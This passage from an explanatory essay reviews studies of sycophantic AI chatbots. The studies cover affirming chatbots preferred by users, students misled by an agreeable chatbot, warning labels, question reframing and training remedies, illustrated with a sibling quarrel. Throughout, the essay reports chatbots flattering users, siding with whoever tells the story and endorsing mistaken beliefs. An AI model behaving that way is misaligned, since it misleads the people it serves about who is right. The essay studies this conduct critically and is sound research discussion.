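The effects weren't concentrated among lonely people or those who already trusted AI advice. The result for trust counts against one version of the machine heuristic. If affirmation drew people towards AI advice because they already believed machines were reliable, it should have had more effect on those who trusted AI most.

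### Which chatbot people choose

In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C, and then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a reliable difference.

People who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely than the other two groups to say they chose it because it "understood me best". They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging chatbot to call their choice the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice. The three groups were about equally likely to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

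These answers suggest that many users can tell sympathy from impartiality, at least when they can compare replies. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, each person used only one kind of chatbot, and those who used an agreeable one thought it was unbiased. People may notice more easily that an affirming reply is one-sided when they also see a critical reply to the same problem. In ordinary use, though, most people see only one answer.

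The reasons people gave are also limited evidence. People gave them after choosing, and someone who has just picked the critical chatbot may cite objectivity because it sounds like a respectable reason. A person could also choose a chatbot because it seems understanding and later cite its verdict as independent proof. The study didn't ask how much weight people would give each chatbot's opinion in an argument with somebody else.

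### Whether people learn to feel understood by agreement

Of the measures taken after each conversation, only felt understanding rose over the three weeks. It rose slightly in the neutral group and more steeply in the affirming group, which also started higher. The chatbots kept no memory, so they could not have been getting to know their users. Something must have changed in the users or in their behavior.

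One possibility is that people learn to associate agreement with being understood. On this view, a user who has received many affirming replies gradually comes to experience each new one as a stronger sign of understanding. A simple model helps to separate this from other kinds of change:

*felt understanding = starting level + a × agreement + b × sessions + c × (agreement × sessions)*

Here *a* is the immediate effect of agreement, and *b* is the change that comes with practice, regardless of how much the chatbot agrees. If the link is learned, *c* should be positive, meaning that agreement has more effect in later sessions than in earlier ones. The neutral group's rise resembles *b*, and the affirming group's steeper rise is what a positive *c* would produce.

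But a steeper rise could have other causes. Familiarity might develop faster with a chatbot that people enjoy using. People might also become more open with an affirming chatbot and write longer, more detailed messages. Its replies would then fit their situation better, giving them good reason to feel more understood even if their reaction to agreement hadn't changed. Researchers could check the conversation logs for this.

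People may also have changed how they used the rating scale. Someone who gives a chatbot 5 out of 7 on the first day, thinking that no machine deserves more, may later give the same kind of reply a 6. Scores for helpfulness and mood didn't rise, which suggests that people hadn't become more generous with all their ratings, but they could have revised their idea of what it means for a chatbot to understand them.

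The results for advice-seeking fit poorly with a link that keeps growing stronger with use. The affirming group was more willing than the neutral group to ask the chatbot for advice early on, and this difference persisted. If continued learning were driving it, the difference should have widened over the weeks. Learning could still have happened in the first few conversations, or during some participants' earlier years of chatbot use.

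Over three weeks of affirmation, people's certainty in their views stayed flat or fell slightly. It was not reliably higher than in the neutral group and did not explain the shift towards AI advice. People seem to have been drawn to the affirming chatbot mainly by how it felt to talk to, not by having their views confirmed. This explanation fits the results better than a simple corroboration account, in which people take agreement as outside support, become surer of their view, and return to the source that confirmed it.

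This doesn't rule out every form of the explanation. Participants rated how certain they were of their perspective, so the ratings may have missed a change in confidence about particular events. Those who were already certain could hardly become more so. People can also act on agreement without feeling surer, and participants in the affirming group were more inclined to act on the advice, which the researchers found to be more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. The driver who murmured "see?" may have been just as sure of her complaints before ChatGPT answered, and still have used the answer to win the argument.

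Ibrahim and colleagues describe their work as the first longitudinal experiment on how sycophantic AI affects its users. They found that the affirming chatbot was no better or worse for emotional well-being than the others, which they report is consistent with studies of similar length by Kirk, Luettgau, Phang and their respective colleagues. They also cite Hwang and colleagues, who tracked how people's companionship with AI develops over time. Such studies could help show whether people generally feel more understood as they use a chatbot more, but testing whether they learn to associate agreement with being understood also requires varying how much the chatbot agrees.

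A direct test would measure people's reactions to the same set of replies before and after several weeks of use. Some replies would agree with the user and others would disagree. Within each group, some would restate the user's situation accurately and others would get an important detail wrong, so that researchers could separate agreement from signs of comprehension. Both times, participants would also rate the same few descriptions of other people who were understood to varying degrees. If those ratings changed, participants would be using the scale differently.

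| Explanation | Understanding felt from agreeing replies | Understanding felt from disagreeing replies | Ratings of the fixed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned link with agreement | Rises | Stays the same or falls | No change |
| Familiarity with the chatbot | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Changed use of the scale | Rises | Rises | Rise |

A test would need to randomly assign people to three weeks with an affirming chatbot, a neutral chatbot that is equally validating, or no chatbot. Some of the test replies should come from an unfamiliar chatbot and some from a person. If three weeks of affirmation made people feel less understood by a friend who disagreed, the learned link would extend well beyond the chatbot.

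Researchers would also have to measure corroboration separately. Before and after each reply, participants could estimate the chance that a neutral witness would confirm a disputed detail, such as whether the brother had tried to call before he sold the car. If agreement raised felt understanding but did not change that estimate, it would comfort people without misleading them about the facts. The experiment should also include a version of the chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, as many now do. That version can learn more about its user over time, so part of any growth in felt understanding would be justified.

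## Whether people notice sycophancy, and what makes them discount it

A person can feel understood by a chatbot and still know that it agrees with nearly everybody. To correct for its agreeableness, they have to notice it, conclude that the chatbot's agreement is weak evidence of who was right, and give up some of the confidence the reply gave them. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation did all this automatically because she recalculated after every reply, but real people can stop at any step.

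Suppose Ana and her brother Tom take turns looking after their father at weekends. Tom cancels on a Friday evening, and Ana loses the money she paid for a trip. She tells the whole family that he is selfish, and a chatbot tells her she was right to. Ana may not notice how readily it agreed, or she may notice and take it for politeness. She may decide that the chatbot's opinion is worthless and still feel vindicated, because she now remembers its arguments as her own.

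### Other people's conversations and one's own

People easily recognise sycophancy when they read somebody else's conversation and answer questions about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for rating sycophancy, developed with 877 people in three samples. Each person read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The final version has eight items measuring agreement with the user, ingratiation (flattery and eagerness to please) and enthusiasm.

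In the second sample, some of the conversations were with a chatbot instructed to agree and flatter, and others were with one instructed to challenge the user. The average sycophancy scores were 4.09 and 2.70 out of 5, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen rating of the agreeable chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the challenging one about 95% of the time. The gap in the third sample was smaller but still very large, at about 1.6 standard deviations.

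The two chatbots were very different, and raters knew from the questions what to look for. A user absorbed in their own problem gets no such help. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied people in that position. The researchers gave 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning two programs to repair, each with four planted errors and a different chatbot to help. When a student had a wrong idea about the fault, one chatbot endorsed it and the other politely corrected it. The researchers designed the two to behave alike otherwise.

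Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and spent more of their time following unhelpful advice. The correcting chatbot weakened their mistaken beliefs, while the agreeable one did not reliably change them. Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed any difference, twelve said no, five mentioned features such as formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described anything related to sycophancy. The study is small, so it could have missed modest differences in the ratings. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice test, people who tried several chatbots on personal matters seemed better at telling them apart.

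Some students noticed a difference but blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because they had asked it poor questions. Another thought it had suggested no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Half the students also said that chatbots they used in everyday life contradicted themselves to agree. People can therefore know about sycophancy in general and still miss it in the conversation they are having.

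Ana knows far more about her family than the students knew about machine learning, but they could run the program to see whether it had improved, and she has no similar check.

### Users who catch the chatbot out

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users recognised sycophancy by its stock praise, such as calling every question excellent. Others tested for it by proposing business ideas they knew to be weak, pretending to be somebody else, or putting the same question to several chatbots. These tests work because they show what the chatbot says when the user is wrong, which a single favourable reply can't do.

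Some users then found ChatGPT's feedback meaningless. One complained that it always gave way when they corrected it, even when they were wrong, and no longer trusted its evaluations. Its praise had convinced another user that a project would succeed, and they gave up the project when they learned that the praise was indiscriminate. That user may have overcorrected, since discounting empty praise should only return a person's confidence to its level before they asked.

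Other users had learned to skip the compliments. But a verdict such as "you were right to tell the family" isn't obviously a compliment, so a reader who skips the praise may still take it for the objective part of the answer.

Noshin and colleagues found these discussions by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, so their study shows how people respond once they notice it, but not how many users notice it.

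### Why an agreeable reply can still seem fair

Ana could truthfully say that the chatbot agreed with her and sincerely call it fair. She can see that it agreed, but not what it would have said if she had been in the wrong, which she would need to know to judge whether it was biased. If she is sure she was right, naive realism also gives her little reason to wonder what it would have said.

Even people with no stake in a conversation don't seem to take a chatbot's agreement as a sign of bias. In Rehani and colleagues' two later samples, ratings of how much the chatbot agreed had almost no correlation with trust in it (−0.01 and 0.02) or with the perceived quality of its information (−0.08 and 0.00). Ingratiation correlated with lower trust (−0.26 and −0.34) and enthusiasm with higher trust (0.24 and 0.25). Raters apparently took fawning as a warning sign but didn't mind one-sidedness. Sun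 and Wang's participants were likewise less suspicious of agreement without praise.

These are correlations, and the scale's name for its agreement items, "uncritical agreement", overstates what they measure. The items cover whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with it or questioned the user's assumptions. A chatbot that agreed for good reasons would also score high, so raters weren't necessarily wrong to trust it.

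### Labels and warnings

A label can tell people something about a source, but they will discount the source's message only if they see why that information matters. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that political messages were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Among the 1,601 participants, those who saw the AI label shifted their views by only about 0.1 points more or less on a 100-point scale than those who saw no label, although more than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it.

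Readers may have been reasonable to ignore the label, because they could weigh the arguments for themselves. Chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI, so a more relevant warning would tell them that the chatbot tends to take their side.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such a warning in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a conflict of their own with an affirming chatbot set up as in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. The groups differed only in the banner shown above the chat throughout. One group saw no banner, and another saw only that the chatbot was an AI, which made no detectable difference. A third group also saw the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group saw that warning and a statement that this behavior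 has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The table compares the last two groups with the group that saw no banner. The figures are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the judgements of the conflict.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning that also mentions harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
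| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The warnings hardly changed how people saw the sycophantic chatbot, although the researchers conclude that they did change this without reliably reducing its influence. With a difference of 0.11, a random person who had read the warning would rate the chatbot as less objective than a random person who hadn't about 53% of the time. Most participants evidently never concluded that the chatbot's agreement was little evidence that they were right, so they had no reason to become less sure of themselves.

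The results on influence are also less settled than the paper's title implies. The estimated fall in feeling right is nearly as large as the fall in perceived objectivity. The researchers set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth having, and both intervals for feeling right extend past it, so the trial can't rule out a small but useful reduction. It does rule out a useful effect of the stronger warning on willingness to repair.

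Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that chatbots flatter them. The influence may also work through the feeling of being understood, which the warnings did not reduce. The warnings' wording also lets people discount them. Ana can believe a warning that the chatbot would agree "even when you are wrong" and still decide that it doesn't matter because she wasn't wrong.

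Warnings may work better when a chatbot argues against what people believe than when it agrees with them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation helped people resist a chatbot trying to change their views. People who want to keep their opinion can use a warning as a reason to do so, but a user whose chatbot agrees with them would have to use it to doubt their own view.

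### One quarrel told from both sides

Users can also get more informative replies by changing what they ask. The table shows which part of the mistaken inference each remedy corrects.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the other person's side | Assuming that the chatbot would back the user whoever told the story | Facts the user doesn't know |
| Hiding which party one is | Taking support for whoever is asking as a neutral verdict | Details left out of the account |
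| Asking without stating a view | Counting one's own opinion twice when the chatbot repeats it | Details left out of the account |
| Requesting the opposing case | Overlooking other explanations | Knowledge of which explanation is true |
| Retraining the model | Treating approval as informative when people in the wrong often get it too | The other person's account |

In Ana's account, Tom let her down on her first free weekend in a year. Tom could say that he had looked after their father on four of the past five weekends, that he had a fever on the Friday and stayed away because their father has weak lungs, and that Ana then called him selfish in front of the whole family. Both accounts can be true, and a chatbot given only one of them might reasonably criticise the other sibling.

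To write Tom's version, Ana has to put back what she left out. She may remember that he said he was ill, which she hadn't believed, and that he had done more than his share that month. She can check both by calling him and looking at a calendar, which may help her more than any verdict. But she can't include what she doesn't know. If she argues his case badly, the chatbot will agree with her again and she will be more confident than she should be.

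Now suppose both versions contain the same facts and only the narrator changes. As in the earlier loan example, there is a 40% chance that the chatbot backs whoever is asking. Otherwise it judges the quarrel on its merits, with an 80% chance of backing Ana if she was right and 20% if she was wrong. Ana starts out 50% sure that she was right, and one approval raises that to 63%. The second answer changes it again.

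| Asked as Ana | Asked as Tom | Chance if she was right | Chance if she was wrong | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs Ana | Backs Ana | 48% | 12% | 80% |
| Backs Ana | Backs Tom | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Backs Tom | Backs Tom | 12% | 48% | 20% |

If the chatbot backs Ana at first and then switches sides, its first approval is no evidence that she is right. If it backs her both times, its approval is as strong evidence as a neutral stranger's. The calculation assumes that a chatbot judging on the merits reaches the same verdict both times.

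In Naveed and Fain's paired posts, an ordinary model cleared both narrators in a quarter of the pairs, so giving a chatbot the other person's account would sometimes reveal that it sides with whoever is narrating. But they ran this check without users and didn't measure whether seeing a chatbot switch sides makes people less sure. The check might work better than a banner because it concerns the user's own quarrel rather than chatbots in general.

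### Changing how the question is put

Ana could instead describe two siblings, A and B, without saying which one she is. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites 2025 research in which first-person opinions drew more sycophancy than third-person ones. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found that rewording "I believe" as "the user believes" helped only slightly, less than telling the model not to be sycophantic. But "the user believes" still reveals whose opinion it is, so they didn't test the effect of hiding which party the user is. Hiding that could help more, though the chatbot may guess from which sibling gets the sympathetic details.

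Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, mainly compared how sycophantically models respond to questions and to statements. They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into matching statements that varied in certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to them all. Two of these models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

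Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale, and were more sycophantic when the statement was worded with more certainty. So among people with a grievance, those who are surest of their case will tend to get the most agreement, because they write most firmly. Answers about social relationships and hobbies were also more sycophantic than answers about medical or mental health topics.

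The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy in responses to statements. Having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. It worked better still when a separate model rewrote the statement, so that the answering model never received the original.

Part of this improvement comes from the study's measure of sycophancy, because a question states no opinion for the model to agree with. The study also used general topics rather than real quarrels, and it had no human users. If Ana tells her whole story and ends with "Was I right to tell the family?", the chatbot can still infer which answer she hopes for, even though she has asked a question. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of chatbot advice on dementia care, recommends open questions instead. Ana might ask what each sibling could fairly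 complain about.

She could also ask the chatbot for the strongest case for Tom. A chatbot can argue the other side of almost any dispute, so its doing so isn't evidence that she was wrong. The case helps if it includes something she hadn't considered and can check, for example that people sometimes cancel late because they kept hoping to feel better.

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider, before answering, what they would say if the user had suggested the opposite. Sycophancy fell almost to zero in all six, and the models still responded to real evidence. A plain instruction to avoid sycophancy helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. A student in Bo and colleagues' study had told ChatGPT to put honesty before validation and found that it made no difference.

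### Changing the model

Developers can reduce sycophancy in training, so users don't have to remember these techniques. In 2023, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* showed that training on artificial examples made Google's PaLM models less likely to repeat a user's opinion. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues split the training reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and one for getting the facts right. This reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points on a standard benchmark.

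A model can also stop agreeing with users without getting better at judging their claims. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that another training method rarely taught models to correct a user's false claim. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model may instead stop changing its answer when it should. For example, if Ana adds that Tom spent the weekend at a party, the model's verdict should change.

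Even a much better model would get only the user's side of the story. Suppose training cut how often a chatbot sides with people who are in the wrong from 51% to 20%, while it still sided with 90% of those in the right. Its approval would then raise the probability that a person is in the right from 50% to 82%, instead of to 64%. But if half of those in the wrong hide their fault in their account, and the chatbot sides with 90% of them too, its approval would raise that probability only to 62%.

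Changing a model's behaviour can affect what people think. Participants who talked to Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the policy statements than those who used the default version. Because the statements were about policy, we can't tell whose opinions improved.

### Understanding without agreement

A chatbot can also show Ana that it understands her without taking a side in the quarrel. It might write, "You'd waited a year for this weekend and lost it the night before, so of course you're angry. I can't tell whether Tom had a good reason. What did he say when he cancelled?" This reply accepts her feelings and makes clear that the chatbot knows only her side, so she is less likely to take its sympathy as support for her story. Answering the question also gives her a chance to mention the fever.

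Research on human disagreements gives some reason to think people would accept this. In 2020, Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues studied conversational receptiveness, which is language that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views, such as acknowledging what the other person has said, hedging one's claims and pointing out common ground. Government executives who wrote this way in policy discussions seemed to people who disagreed with them to be better teammates and advisers. Wikipedia editors who did so received fewer personal attacks.

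In Ren and Schaumberg's listening experiments, people often thought that someone who disagreed with them had listened poorly, however well that person had listened. Withholding a verdict is milder than disagreeing, but it may not seem so to a user who expects support. Rehani and colleagues found that raters also judged chatbots more empathetic the more they agreed (a correlation of 0.34 in both samples). They cite research in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, particularly with users who expressed vulnerability. Sympathy and agreement therefore seem hard to separate, both in people's judgments and in models' behaviour. The benchmark *FIGS* (2026) is designed to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy, which developers would need to reduce sycophancy while keeping empathy.

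### Whether people would lose needed comfort

Less affirmation could hurt people who rely on it. Noshin and colleagues found many users who valued ChatGPT's support, especially people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. By the researchers' word counts, positive and negative sentiment about sycophancy each made up roughly a tenth of the discussion. These users' accounts can't show how they would have fared with a chatbot that was kind but less agreeable.

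Experiments suggest that most of the comfort people get from a chatbot doesn't depend on it taking their side. In Rathje and colleagues' political conversations, validation made the chatbot enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people more certain. In Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study, the affirming chatbot did no more for emotional well-being over three weeks than the neutral one. A chatbot could probably stay warm and side with users much less, and most of them would lose little.

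The harm could be greater for someone whose partner has spent years telling them that everything is their fault. A chatbot that answers every account of cruelty by raising the partner's point of view would repeat part of the harm the partner did. It can say plainly, without having seen the events, that what they describe is abuse and that they don't deserve it. A person who lived through the events seldom needs a chatbot to confirm that they happened.
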